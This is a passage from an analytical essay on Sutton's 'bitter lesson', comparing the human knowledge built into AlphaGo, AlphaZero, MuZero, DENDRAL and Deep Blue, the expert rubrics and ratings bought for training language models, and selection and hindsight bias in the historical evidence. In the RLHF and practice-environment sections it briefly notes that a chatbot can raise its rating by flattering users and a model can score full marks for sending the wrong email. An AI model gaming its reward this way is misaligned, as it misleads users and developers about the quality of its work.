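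Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain how learning theory can recommend some methods over others despite Wolpert's result. Many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model, meaning a set of candidate rules. Theory can show that an algorithm will probably find one of the better rules in the set, but not that the set is a good one. Suppose the oatmeal learner's model contains only rules that depend on at most one feature. The six bowls then rule out every rule except "no bowl is tasty". If the model also includes rules with two features, "hot, bright bowls are tasty" fits just as well, so the data no longer single out one rule.

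This makes Brooks's criticism more precise. Even if the algorithm is completely general, someone has to supply the candidate rules for each application, and they may use knowledge of the task to do so.

### Three things that can happen to a piece of knowledge

When a new system does without something that people built into an older one, there are three possible outcomes:

- *Removed*: people no longer supply the knowledge in any form, and the system learns it or manages without it.
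- *Replaced by a more general assumption*: people supply something less specific that also suits other tasks. In computer vision, convolution replaced hand-written descriptions of the parts of objects.
- *Moved elsewhere*: people still supply the same knowledge, but in another part of the project, such as the training data or a simulator.

Brooks describes the last of these as if it were the only one. DeepMind's game programs are a good test because each successor to AlphaGo dropped something the previous program had used.

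| Human contribution | AlphaGo (2016) | AlphaGo Zero (2017) | AlphaZero (2017) | MuZero (2019) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of human games | Yes | No | No | No | Removed |
| Hand-made features of positions | Yes | No | No | No | Replaced by a general network design |
| Symmetries of the Go board | Yes | Yes | No | No | Removed |
| Game rules inside the search | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Moved to the program that runs the games |
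| Tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Still built in |
| Convolutional network | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Still built in |

### Human games, features and symmetries

AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games, while AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and played only against itself. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018) quotes DeepMind's conclusion that self-play alone took just a few more hours of training than learning from experts and eventually led to much better play.

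AlphaZero then did the same in chess, where it trained on 44 million games against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero discovered all of the 12 most common human openings and played them often. Nobody had supplied these openings, so this knowledge really was removed, and the program learned it for itself.

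The chess program Stockfish scored positions by hand-made features such as pawn structure, king safety and trapped pieces. It also had a book of openings and a table of perfect play for positions with few pieces left. AlphaZero had none of this and did not lose any of the 100 games they played in 2017.

AlphaZero's network received each position as a stack of grids the size of the board. One grid might mark the player's own pawns and another the opponent's. The stack had 17 grids for Go, 119 for chess and 362 for shogi. The designers needed to know the rules to draw up these grids, but not how to play well. Silver and colleagues acknowledge the grid format as domain knowledge, since it matches the shape of the board. When they described moves in chess and shogi with a plain list instead of grids, training was slightly slower and the final result almost identical.

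More surprisingly, AlphaZero gave up knowledge about symmetry that was exactly right. Rotating or reflecting a Go board does not change the value of the position, so each position has eight equivalent versions. AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight, and during the search they rotated or reflected positions at random before evaluating them. Chess lacks these symmetries because pawns move only forward, so AlphaZero did not use them in any of its three games, including Go.

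AlphaZero still beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, by 60 games to 40. This does not show that leaving out the symmetry did no harm, because the two programs differed in other ways and DeepMind had trained its strongest AlphaGo Zero for far longer.

### Where the rules went

AlphaZero's search relied on the rules for three things: the position after each move, the list of legal moves and the end of the game. MuZero replaced all three with a learned model:

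1. A network turns the current position into a set of numbers called a hidden state.
2. For each move under consideration, a second network predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
3. A third network estimates, from each hidden state, which moves are promising and who is likely to win.
4. The search repeats the second and third steps to look further ahead.

MuZero learns to predict moves, results and rewards, and its hidden states do not have to resemble a board. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) report in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go.

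People still had to program the rules, because MuZero learned by playing games that another program ran. That program also gave it the legal moves in the actual position, but not in the future positions it searched. The designers used their knowledge of the rules to choose the input, too. In chess, 50 moves by each player without progress end the game in a draw, so they gave MuZero the last 100 positions instead of the last eight to let it predict draws correctly.

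Brooks is right that the knowledge of the rules moved, but this is partly because games are artificial. A robot that practised in the real world instead of a simulator could learn how objects fall without anyone programming gravity.

### Tree search and network design

All four programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which none learned from experience. They also used convolutional networks, which suit Go particularly well because the same pattern of stones can occur anywhere on the board and stones directly affect their neighbours. These networks suit chess less well, since a queen can cross the whole board in one move and a pawn's options depend on its row.

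AlphaZero learned chess with the design DeepMind had developed for Go. *Learning to Play* (2026) suggests that this design must contain some element of general learning, although a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The success in chess is good evidence that the design was not specific to Go. It doesn't show that the design's convolutional network was the best choice for chess, because AlphaZero also had 5,000 specialized chips to generate its training games.

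### Marcus's case that AlphaZero was no blank slate

DeepMind wrote that AlphaGo Zero started *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. Marcus objects that a true blank slate would have no built-in knowledge or ways of representing things, and only a minimal learning algorithm. AlphaGo Zero was built with tree search, convolution, the rules of Go and the symmetries of its board. Most of the 17 researchers on the paper were also deeply familiar with Go, and one, Fan Hui, had been European champion.

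He also compares these programs with one that DeepMind built in 2015 to play Atari video games. That program was closer to a blank slate, because it learned from the screen and the score, without rules, game-specific features or tree search. Marcus assumes that it could not have mastered Go, and infers that the Go programs owe part of their strength to what people built into them. The assumption is reasonable, but he had no test of it.

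MuZero later tested some of his other expectations. He had thought it unlikely that DeepMind could remove more human knowledge and do as well, but MuZero did as well without rules in its search. He also expected that one system for both board games and Atari would need more built-in machinery than either of the existing programs. This is harder to judge, because MuZero lacked the rules but needed a way to handle rewards that arrive during a game. Its designers also used different settings for the two kinds of game, such as 800 simulations per move for board games and 50 for Atari.

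The experiments support Marcus on tree search. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man without search, it learned more slowly and reached a much lower score than with search. Marcus had even underestimated search, which he thought was of little value in Atari games.

Brooks's evidence refutes the claim that AlphaZero began as a blank slate, but it is less effective against the bitter lesson. Brooks treats human ingenuity and knowledge of a task as much the same thing, while Sutton's historical claim concerns only knowledge of the task. Inventing Monte Carlo tree search took ingenuity, but the method contains no facts about Go. People contributed plenty of ingenuity to AlphaZero, but far less advice about how to play than Deep Blue's builders gave it.

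### Whether Sutton's exception is circular

Sutton's advice allows built-in "meta-methods", which include tree search and learning networks, so he wasn't asking for a blank slate. A defender could add that an assumption that helps with many tasks is different from thousands of assumptions built in for a single task. Deep Blue's features were useless outside chess, while AlphaZero used the same search in chess, shogi and Go.

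Meta-methods contain assumptions too. In *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (1982), Utgoff and Mitchell wanted a learner to extend the language in which it describes concepts, because a fixed language might be unable to express the right one. But their proposal used several sources of knowledge to suggest the extensions. Gordon and desJardins describe changing a bias as a search through possible biases. Someone has to decide what that search covers and where it starts, so the assumptions are now about how to choose a bias, and each can serve more tasks.

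A computer could still make many of the design choices that Brooks attributes to people. Goldblum and colleagues imagine choosing among 100 million models by testing each on the same 20,000 examples. With more than 99% probability, the chosen model's error on new cases would be within 3.4 percentage points of its test error. They call this procedure impractical because someone would have to train all the models, but it shows that choosing among them takes surprisingly little data.

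The defence works only if researchers can recognize a general assumption before they know which method won. If they call an assumption general because it kept working as computing grew, then "general methods win in the long run" is true by definition. Calling a method general partly because it improves with computation comes close to the same circularity. To avoid this, researchers would have to judge generality on other grounds and then measure how much each method gains from compute.

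One possible measure of these assumptions is length. Goldblum and colleagues note that a few lines of code can express important symmetries, and that a 280-character program can specify a nearly state-of-the-art vision network. Deep Blue's features would take far more code. But the vision program is this short only because it uses PyTorch, a software library in which people have already written operations such as convolution. A single, very specific rule, such as "put rooks on open files", can also be short, so a fair comparison would count everything a system needs for its task, including the relevant parts of the library.

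Reuse is another possible measure, but it depends on how people count tasks. Chess, Go and shogi could be three tasks, or one kind of task in which two players take turns and can see the whole board. Marcus takes the second view, and expects AlphaZero's methods to work less well on problems less like these games. The measure at least isn't circular, because some methods on the losing side also meet it, such as MYCIN's inference engine, which PUFF reused.

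A more practical measure is how much people have to change before a system can take on its next task. To get from Go to chess, DeepMind had to supply new rules and grids, adjust the amount of random exploration and stop using the board's symmetries. Adapting Deep Blue to Go would have meant replacing nearly all its chess knowledge. Researchers can estimate this work before the new system plays a game, so the measure does not depend on who wins. Systems differ on it by degree, and it is close to Brooks's proposal that researchers count the total cost of a solution, including human ingenuity.

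Sutton's essay names symmetries among the things researchers should not build in, yet rotational symmetry does well on all these measures. It takes little code and applies to many problems about objects in space, and its apparent advantage grew with compute in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiments on molecules. It therefore has a good claim to be one of the general assumptions that Sutton's defenders would allow.

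## Human knowledge in training data and objectives

People's knowledge can enter a learning system through its training data and objectives as well as its network design. Developers choose the data and define what counts as success, and other people label examples, demonstrate tasks or judge the system's answers. A system with no medical rules in its code may therefore still depend on a great deal of work by doctors.

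| Input | What a person has to know | What the person provides |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and filtering of data | Which material is reliable and relevant | A list of sources, or a filter that rejects bad material |
| Labels | Which category an item belongs to | "Stop sign" attached to a photograph |
| Demonstrations | How to do the task | A finished example, such as an ideal answer to a medical question |
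| Preferences | Which of several answers is better | A rating or ranking |
| Reward definitions | Which outcome counts as success | A formula or program, such as one point for winning a game |
| Grading criteria | What a good answer should contain | A written checklist |

People can pass on tacit knowledge through labels, demonstrations or preferences because they do not have to state a rule. Reward definitions and grading criteria, however, require someone to put a standard into words or code.

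Filtering falls somewhere in between. The developers of a medical model might exclude websites that sell miracle cures. They need to know which sites are unreliable, but not what is wrong with each claim on them.

Alice Chiao, an emergency physician, provides demonstrations through Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to train AI systems. In Fast Company Middle East's *How human expertise is quietly powering AI*, she describes entering puzzling cases from her own practice to see where a model fails. She then writes an ideal response, which might rank one diagnosis higher than the model did. She has to know the right ranking for that patient but does not need a general rule for ranking diagnoses.

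Preferences ask even less of the expert. AI companies used them to turn language models into chatbots, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Dzieza and Field (2025), in *Feeding the machine*, a report for The Verge, describe how it works:

1. Contractors rate the quality of a chatbot's responses.
2. A second model learns to predict the ratings.
3. The chatbot trains further, and the second model rewards it for responses that people would probably like.

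A rating does not show why one answer was better, so a chatbot can raise its score by flattering users. This is much easier to learn than checking facts against reliable sources.

### Brooks's objection to labels

Brooks argues that people who label data are engineering knowledge into the system. In his example, a network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, he says, because they know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. The network could not easily use this fact, because the colour that a camera records depends on the light as well as the sign. Human vision largely corrects for the light, an ability called colour constancy.

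Engineers could build a colour constancy stage into the network or collect enough labelled images for the network to learn colour constancy. Brooks calls the second option "just as much building knowledge in" as the first.

But the two options require different knowledge. Engineers need a theory of how light changes the recorded colour to build the stage, while people only need to recognize a stop sign to label the images. Each label is a fact about one photograph, and the network has to learn what the photographs have in common. It can learn the wrong pattern even when every label is correct, as with the melanoma detector that surgical skin markings could mislead.

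Brooks's argument is stronger when the people collecting the data already know what they want the network to learn. If engineers photograph the same signs at noon, at dusk and under street lamps because they know that light changes the recorded colour, they have moved their knowledge from the network to the dataset. Augmenting the data with rotated copies does the same with knowledge of symmetry. But if a company trains on whatever its cars' cameras record, nobody has supplied the knowledge about light, even if people have labelled every image.

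His claim is also more convincing as a point about effort than about knowledge. Labelling millions of images can take more work than designing one stage of a network, but the labellers didn't necessarily supply the same knowledge as the designer would have.

### From ratings to grading criteria

AI companies have recently been asking experts for something closer to rules. Reinforcement learning needs a clear sign of success, which many professional tasks lack. Go has a winner and a program either runs or doesn't, but a legal brief has no such test. Companies therefore pay lawyers, consultants and other professionals to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging an answer. According to Dzieza and Field, a rubric can contain more than a dozen criteria, and it is not unusual for people to spend 10 hours or more refining one.

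HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, contains nearly 50,000 grading criteria, which vary by question. For a question about an unresponsive neighbour, a response gets credit if it advises the user to check for a pulse. That question has 18 other criteria, including advice to find a defibrillator and perform CPR.

A grader scores a response by checking it against each criterion in the rubric and adding up the points. Suppose each of the 19 criteria is worth one point. A response that meets 12 of them scores 63%, and one that meets 10 scores 53%. But if only the second response mentions CPR, it may well be the better advice. Making CPR worth five points raises the maximum to 23, so the first response scores 52% and the second 61%. These weights are invented, but they show that experts may have to judge how much each criterion matters as well as which criteria to include.

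Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, describes another way to handle this. In a Mercor test of consumer tasks such as shopping, a response has to achieve the user's main goal before it can earn further credit. Contrary Research also notes that a language model can do the grading, so developers can score many attempts without paying an expert to read each one.

A criterion such as "advise CPR if the neighbour has no pulse" looks much like one of MYCIN's rules, but a model needs its rubric only during training. It may then apply what it learned to a case that no rubric covered, whereas an expert system looks up its rules each time it runs and cannot answer if none applies. An expert writing a rubric also has to say only what a good answer contains, not how to arrive at it.

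Rubrics can still miss the part of a skill that experts find hardest to write down. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* profiles Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida who also works for Mercor. Her team writes tasks based on fictional cases, such as drafting the developmental history of a pupil who needs an individual education plan. The model receives interview notes, school records and a medical report, and another team reviews its response. Kozak estimates that about 70% of effective social work lies in its human side, such as listening and connecting with people. A model could therefore write perfect case histories and still lack most of what makes a social worker effective.

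### The market for expert knowledge

AI companies spent more than $10 billion on training data in 2025, according to rough estimates that Dzieza and Field collected from investors and industry insiders. About five companies accounted for the vast majority of that spending. The total is hard to check. The two largest suppliers that Dzieza and Field report on are Scale AI, which reportedly expected $2 billion in revenue in 2025, and Surge AI, which reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024. Their combined revenue is about a third of the estimate, and some of Scale's revenue comes from selling applications.

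Newer figures show that individual suppliers are growing rapidly. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The Information also reported that Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, was earning nearly $1 billion a year from AI training, up from $550 million that January. Gross revenue includes what these companies pay their experts, so it overstates what they keep.

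Investors valued Mercor at $20 billion in November 2026, about twice its value a year earlier (CNA, *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round*, 2026). Mercor's co-founder Foody (2026) announced the deal in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, where he wrote that demand for specialized knowledge "compounds" as models improve. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but experts' average pay at Mercor also rose, from just above $85 an hour in late 2025 to $111 in 2026, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. Foody says that AI companies want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply.

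Some of the money pays for practice environments, which are simplified copies of the software people use at work. In these environments, a model can try to send an email or update a customer's record, and a program or rubric scores the result. The designers have to know how the software behaves and which steps matter. For example, if they check only whether the email went out, the model gets full marks for sending the wrong message. Mercor has bought Deeptune, a company whose staff spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications.

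### Whether the old bottleneck has returned

Writing rubrics is about as slow as the work that Feigenbaum called a bottleneck. His group needed just under 50 hours of a physiologist's time for PUFF's 55 rules, which is a little over one rule an hour. A person who spends 10 hours on a rubric with a dozen criteria works at almost the same pace.

The number of experts has changed far more than their speed. According to Dagens PS, Mercor pays out more than $4 million a day, which buys about 36,000 hours of work at its average rate. Cyc took 2,000 person-years in total, or 4 million hours if a person works 2,000 hours a year. Mercor's contractors now work that many hours in about four months.

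Whether this is enough depends on how far a model can generalize from what experts provide. Foody told Dzieza and Field that reinforcement learning has a "limited generalization radius", so AI companies need tests for every skill they want to improve. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, predicts that progress will depend mainly on getting high-quality human data in each field. He points out that if models generalized as well as AI companies hope, they would need less human data as they improved, but the companies are buying more.

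Rising spending on expert data is only weak evidence for Kang's view, because AI companies would also buy more of it if each purchase had become more useful, just as they bought more computing when it got cheaper.

Companies might be able to afford training data for every occupational task even if models generalized very poorly. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* uses a list of 18,797 tasks that make up American occupations. If learning one task never helped a model with another, and each task needed 100 rubrics at 10 hours each, covering the list would take about 19 million hours. At $111 an hour, that is $2.1 billion, roughly a fifth of the estimated spending in 2025. The 100 rubrics are a guess, and some tasks might need thousands, but the cost would not obviously stop companies from covering the whole list.

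Keeping the knowledge current could be harder. Foody says an agent needs to know both how people generally do a task and how a particular company does it, and companies differ in their systems, policies and standards. Kang expects companies to keep buying data as their ways of working change. XCON's maintainers had the same problem when half their rules changed every year. A company can avoid some of this work by giving a model its procedures as a document instead of turning them into training data, which Kambhampati criticized.

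### Experts who struggle to find mistakes

Experts are finding it harder to write tasks that the best models fail. In 2025 a linguistics expert told Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information that he used to come up with three or four such tasks a week for OpenAI's o3, but could come up with only one or two for its successor, GPT-5.

The mathematician Bogdan Grechuk, who writes problems for Surge AI, has had a similar experience. In an interview with the company, he described a problem that GPT-5, Gemini and Claude all got wrong, although GPT-5 could solve it once he gave it the steps of the correct method. Dagens PS reports that by 2026 he was writing problems he felt sure no model would solve for two years, then watching ChatGPT answer them in half an hour. NDTV reports that another mathematician, Bartosz Naskręcki, spent nearly 20 years developing a problem that GPT-5.4 solved in one of 11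 attempts.

Mathematics may be a special case because computers can check many of the answers, so results from professional work are more informative. According to Contrary Research, every leading model in January 2026 completed less than 25% of the tasks in APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of banking, consulting and legal work. By autumn, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed a best score of 75.5%. Mercor had revised the test in between, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the revision alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

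These results could mean that the bottleneck is easing because less knowledge remains to transfer, or that it is tightening because experts now need longer to find each gap. Mercor told Fast Company Middle East that some projects have such high requirements that it has to seek out specific people by name. In practice, how much more expert help a model needs depends on whether its remaining mistakes matter to users. A model that fails only on puzzles that take a linguist days to construct may need little more help with linguistics, but one that still fails a quarter of ordinary banking tasks clearly needs more help with banking.

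The APEX-Agents scores also can't show how the models improved. The models may have generalized better, or their developers may have bought more training tasks like those in the test. Mercor also sells such training tasks.

### Answers that a computer can check

Automatic checking lets a model learn a lot from a little human input. Once an expert writes a mathematics problem with a known answer, the model can attempt it a thousand times and learn from the attempts that succeed. Developers can use more computing on the same problem without more work from the expert. Dzieza and Field say that OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 became skilled at mathematics and coding this way, from sets of problems and a few worked examples, and learned to backtrack and compare approaches in the process.

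People still supply the problems and the test, and the test may cover only part of what they want. Code can run correctly and still be slow or hard to maintain. Models that do well on self-contained coding problems have done worse on ordinary engineering work, where success is harder to define. Dzieza and Field report that AI companies therefore hired software engineers to create more realistic tasks. They also say that law has so far been less suitable for this kind of training than software.

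Sutton told Patel that language models use massive computation but also a great deal of human knowledge, so he was unsure whether they are an example of the bitter lesson. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, because such systems can get more data than people can provide.

A model could also write its own grading criteria. This would save experts' time wherever the model can already recognize a good answer more reliably than it can produce one. It would not help with knowledge the model lacks. A model that has never learned about a drug interaction will not write a criterion that penalizes answers for ignoring it, and if the same model grades the answers, the grading will not reveal the mistake. Someone has to check the criteria, or the developers have to test them against a later outcome, such as a patient's recovery.

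### No common unit for human knowledge

Researchers would need to measure human knowledge to decide whether a new system contains less of it than an old one, or the same knowledge in a different place. They have no agreed unit, and the obvious candidates lead to very different results. The table compares PUFF's rules with a million labels that each assign a photograph to one of 1,000 everyday categories.

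| Measure | PUFF's 55 rules | A million image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under 50 hours | About 830 hours |
| Cost at 2026 pay | About $5,500 | $10,000 to $21,000 |
| Information | About 130,000 bits | Up to 10 million bits |
| Expertise | Years of medical training | Ordinary eyesight and vocabulary |

The figures assume three seconds per label, 300 characters per rule and 8 bits per character. One label among 1,000 categories carries at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Labelling pay is assumed to be $12 to $25 an hour, the range Dagens PS gives for simple tasks. PUFF's hours leave out the engineers' time. The labels contain two to four times as much human input as PUFF by cost, about 17 times as much by time and up to 76 times as much by information. Yet most people would say that PUFF contains more expert knowledge.

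Spending is an especially misleading measure of how much language models depend on human knowledge. Companies may have spent $10 billion on training data in 2025, about 1% of the industry's capital spending, which Epoch AI puts at nearly $1 trillion a year. But much of the knowledge in a language model comes from text that people wrote for other purposes, and developers often paid nothing for it.

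Gojayev and Fortuna (2026), in *A 3D Characterization Framework for Intelligent Sequential Decision Making*, try ranking human input instead. They rate a system as high, medium or low on seven components, which cover its design, training and use. For example, a design rates high if people specify exactly how the system represents a problem, and low if the system learns its own representation.

How training data is classified depends on the definition of human input, which in this scheme is how much developers specify about what a system should learn. Training a language model on unlabelled text therefore counts as low human input, while training a small program on tasks designed by an expert counts as high. The language model's training text may include thousands of medical textbooks, but the scheme doesn't count their writers' knowledge as human input.

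The ratings also can't be added up, so if one system rates high on design and low on training, and another rates the opposite, the scheme does not show which contains less human knowledge. Gojayev and Fortuna can still use the scheme to see where the human input and the difficulty lie. They compared several methods on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In one method, a language model wrote the code that generates legal moves, and a program checked the code against tests prepared in advance. The designers no longer had to write the moves by hand, but they needed the tests to catch the model's mistakes, and the method used far more time and memory than the older ones.

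Researchers can sometimes do without a unit for human knowledge by removing one input and measuring what it takes to restore the system's performance. DeepMind did something close to this when it trained AlphaGo Zero without human games, and the program played better than one that had learned from them. Researchers could similarly train a language model without any text about medicine, then measure how much computing, practice and expert feedback it takes for the model to catch up. If computing and practice were enough, people would have supplied less knowledge, but if catching up took thousands of new rubrics from doctors, people would only have supplied the knowledge in another form.

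## Selection and hindsight in the historical case

Measuring the human knowledge in each system would help settle which approach won a particular contest, but not how often general methods win. For that, Sutton relies on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, which he introduces as some of the most prominent examples of researchers learning the lesson late. That criterion excludes any field in which engineered knowledge kept winning, so the list can't show how common such fields are.

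### What four chosen cases can show

This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because cases entered the evidence on account of how they turned out. Suppose one person thinks general methods eventually win in half of all fields, and another thinks they win in 90%. If someone picked four fields at random, the chance that general methods had won in all four would be:

0.5^4 = 0.06, or 1 in 16, on the first view

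0.9^4 = 0.66, or about 2 in 3, on the second view

Four wins would therefore favour the 90% view by a factor of about ten, and a reader who began undecided between the two views should end up about 91% sure of it. But if an author picks only fields where general methods won, four wins are certain under both views and so don't favour either.

Real selection is usually less extreme. If general methods win in a share p of all fields, and a win is k times as likely to enter the evidence as any other result, then a case in the evidence has a probability of kp ÷ (kp + 1 − p) of being a win.

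| Chance of a win entering the evidence, compared with other results | Chance of four wins if p = 50% | Chance of four wins if p = 90% | Support for 90% over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 6% | 66% | 10.5 to 1 |
| 3 times as high | 32% | 86% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 10 times as high | 68% | 96% | 1.4 to 1 |
| Only wins enter | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |

Even moderate selection removes most of the support. The calculation also treats the four fields as independent, which they are not. Deep learning produced the latest gains in both speech and vision, and Go programmers could learn from decades of work on chess. If the four fields amount to two independent cases, the evidence would favour the 90% view by only 3.2 to 1, even if the fields had been selected at random.

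Selection is less of a problem for comparisons within a field. AlphaGo Zero played better than a program that had learned from human games, and this is evidence about Go regardless of why Go was chosen. But a list of wins cannot establish what caused them, because the supposed cause may also have been present in the losses. Weather forecasters, for example, also had cheaper computers, but for decades they used them to run physicists' equations in finer detail.

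### A general method that failed

A history built around breakthroughs leaves out general methods that never produced one. The best-known early example is the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began in 1957. Their previous program, the Logic Theorist, had proved theorems, but all its methods and knowledge were specific to propositional logic. According to Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), the three wanted a single system that could model human behaviour in many domains.

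UT Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)* describes how the program worked. It compared the current state with the goal, identified the differences, and consulted a table that linked each kind of difference to actions that might reduce it. Someone planning a trip from Pittsburgh to London might reason the same way. The main difference is distance, the table links long distances to flying, and flying requires getting to an airport, which is an easier problem.

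The GPS procedure was general, but people had to supply the states, actions and table for each new area. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell focused more and more on the limitations and inflexibilities that kept GPS and his other early programs from becoming a fully general theory of the mind.

Feigenbaum and Sutton drew opposite lessons from this period. *On Generality and Problem Solving* (Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, 1971), published after a 1968 talk, describes a "law of nature" by which a problem solver loses power as it becomes more general and gains power from information about its task. This idea was later summed up as "knowledge is power".

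Their main evidence was DENDRAL, a program that worked out a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum. One part could list every chemically plausible molecule with a given formula, and another could predict the spectrum of any of them. Together they could in principle solve any problem in the program's range, but the first part produced too many candidates and the second took too long to test each one. Amines, a family of molecules that contain nitrogen, have 1,238 possible structures with 10 carbon atoms and 14.7 million with 20.

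The team therefore added specialist rules for each chemical family. Before the search began, these rules used the spectrum to work out which pieces the molecule must contain. With data from a second instrument, the rules could sometimes reduce the 14.7 million candidates to one. The amine problems took about half a second on average, and Feigenbaum and colleagues estimated that the specialist methods could be up to 30,000 times faster than the program's most general ones.

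A chemist in 1971 had good reason to prefer the rules. If computing power doubled every two years, machines would take about 30 years to become 30,000 times as fast. Even then, because the number of amine structures grows about 2.6-fold with each extra carbon atom, they could handle only about 11 more carbon atoms if running time is proportional to the number of structures.

In a 1977 paper, Feigenbaum wrote that intelligent programs "must be knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor", and that evidence from his own laboratory and all others had only confirmed this. He drew the paper's examples from his own group's work, so his lesson has a selection problem too. Expert systems later stalled, and his earlier confidence shows how easily a good researcher can infer a general law from one period's successes.

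Sutton's defenders could reply that GPS was not the kind of general method he meant. Newell and Simon modelled it on human problem solving, so its failure could count as another failed attempt to build in how people think. GPS was also a form of search, and search later succeeded. These points are reasonable, but they mean that either side can cite the same program as evidence. DENDRAL is also hard to classify, because its specialist rules narrowed the general search but did not replace it.

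### Tasks that stop counting as AI

Successful engineered knowledge can also disappear from the record because people stop calling the task AI. Nielsen makes this objection, citing operating systems and pocket calculators. Symbolic integration, which means finding an exact formula for an integral, is a closer example because it started out as AI. James Slagle wrote a program for it at MIT in 1961. Students now use computer algebra software, much of it based on explicit mathematical algorithms, without thinking of it as AI.

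Suppose explicit programming had solved 10 of 20 difficult tasks and general methods had solved the other 10. If people stopped calling six of the tasks solved by explicit programming AI, general methods would seem to account for 10 of 14 AI successes, or 71%, even though no system had improved.

People can also stop calling successful learning systems AI. Few people think of a spam filter as AI, though it usually learns from examples. If two of the ten tasks solved by general methods were also no longer counted as AI, the apparent share would be 8 out of 12, or 67%. The size of the distortion depends on how often people reclassify each kind of success, and nobody has counted this.

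### The chess knowledge in Deep Blue

Sutton describes Deep Blue's approach as simpler and based on search, but its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), give chess knowledge far more credit than he does. *Deep Blue* describes two versions of the machine, one that lost to Kasparov and one that beat him.

| | February 1996 | May 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Result against Kasparov | Lost 4–2 | Won 3.5–2.5 |
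| Chess chips | 216 | 480 |
| Positions searched per second | 50–100 million | 126 million on average in searches longer than a minute |
| Evaluation features | About 6,400 | More than 8,000 |

After Deep Blue lost to Garry Kasparov in 1996, its team decided that the machine's search was acceptable. The team spent the vast majority of its time before the rematch designing, testing and tuning a new evaluation function, the part that scores a position. Some of the new features addressed mistakes from the 1996 games, and others came from test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. The machine also used a database of grandmaster games.

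The extra speed probably increased search depth only slightly. If the number of positions grows sixfold with each step, searching 1.3 to 2.5 times as many positions adds 0.1 to 0.5 of a step. This suggests that the new chess knowledge mattered, although the two versions differed in other ways and six games are too few to separate skill from luck.

According to slides about the chip from the engineering conference Hot Chips, "chip speed is secondary" and one goal was to include every evaluation term from chess books. The hardware was specialized too. Campbell and colleagues call the chip's move generator effectively a "silicon chessboard", so it would have been useless for Go.

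Deep Blue still supports part of Sutton's account. It searched far more positions than earlier programs, and without that search its knowledge would not have beaten Kasparov. But it was a hybrid of search and engineered knowledge, so its victory is hard to credit to general methods alone. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) attributes the success of game programs to a combination of better understanding of the problems, new algorithms and faster hardware.

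The same problem arises with learning methods. TechTalks' *The real “Bitter Lesson” of artificial intelligence* points out that reinforcement learning, Sutton's own field, developed from behaviourism, a psychological theory that explains behaviour through stimuli and responses. Reinforcement learning was therefore partly an attempt to build in how people thought minds worked. It can still be a general method, but a critic in 1980 might well have classed it as engineered knowledge.

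### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In one experiment, participants read an account of a war in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group was told nothing about the result, and four other groups were each told a different supposed result. Everyone then estimated how likely each of the four outcomes had been, given the account.

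| Outcome | Average estimate from readers who knew no result | Average estimate from readers who believed this was the result |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Participants who thought an outcome had happened rated it as more likely than other participants did, even for the three outcomes that had not happened. Fischhoff then asked new participants to answer as if they did not know the result, and asked others to guess how uninformed readers had answered. Both groups still gave the supposed result too high a probability.

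In a study with Ruth Beyth the same year, Fischhoff asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to Beijing and Moscow, then later asked them to recall their predictions. When people believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. This is a reason to be cautious about researchers' memories of what "everyone knew" in 1975.

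Guilbault and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found that hindsight bias had a modest average effect of about 0.39 standard deviations. This average does not show that any particular historical judgement is wrong.

Hindsight matters in judging Sutton's statement that building human knowledge into speech and game programs was "a colossal waste of researcher's time". He says this became clear once massive computation became available and someone found a way to use it well. Researchers in the 1970s could predict cheaper computers from the existing trend, but they had much less basis for predicting whether or when anyone would find the right methods. DENDRAL's designers would have had to give up a speed-up of up to 30,000-fold for a general method that did not yet exist.

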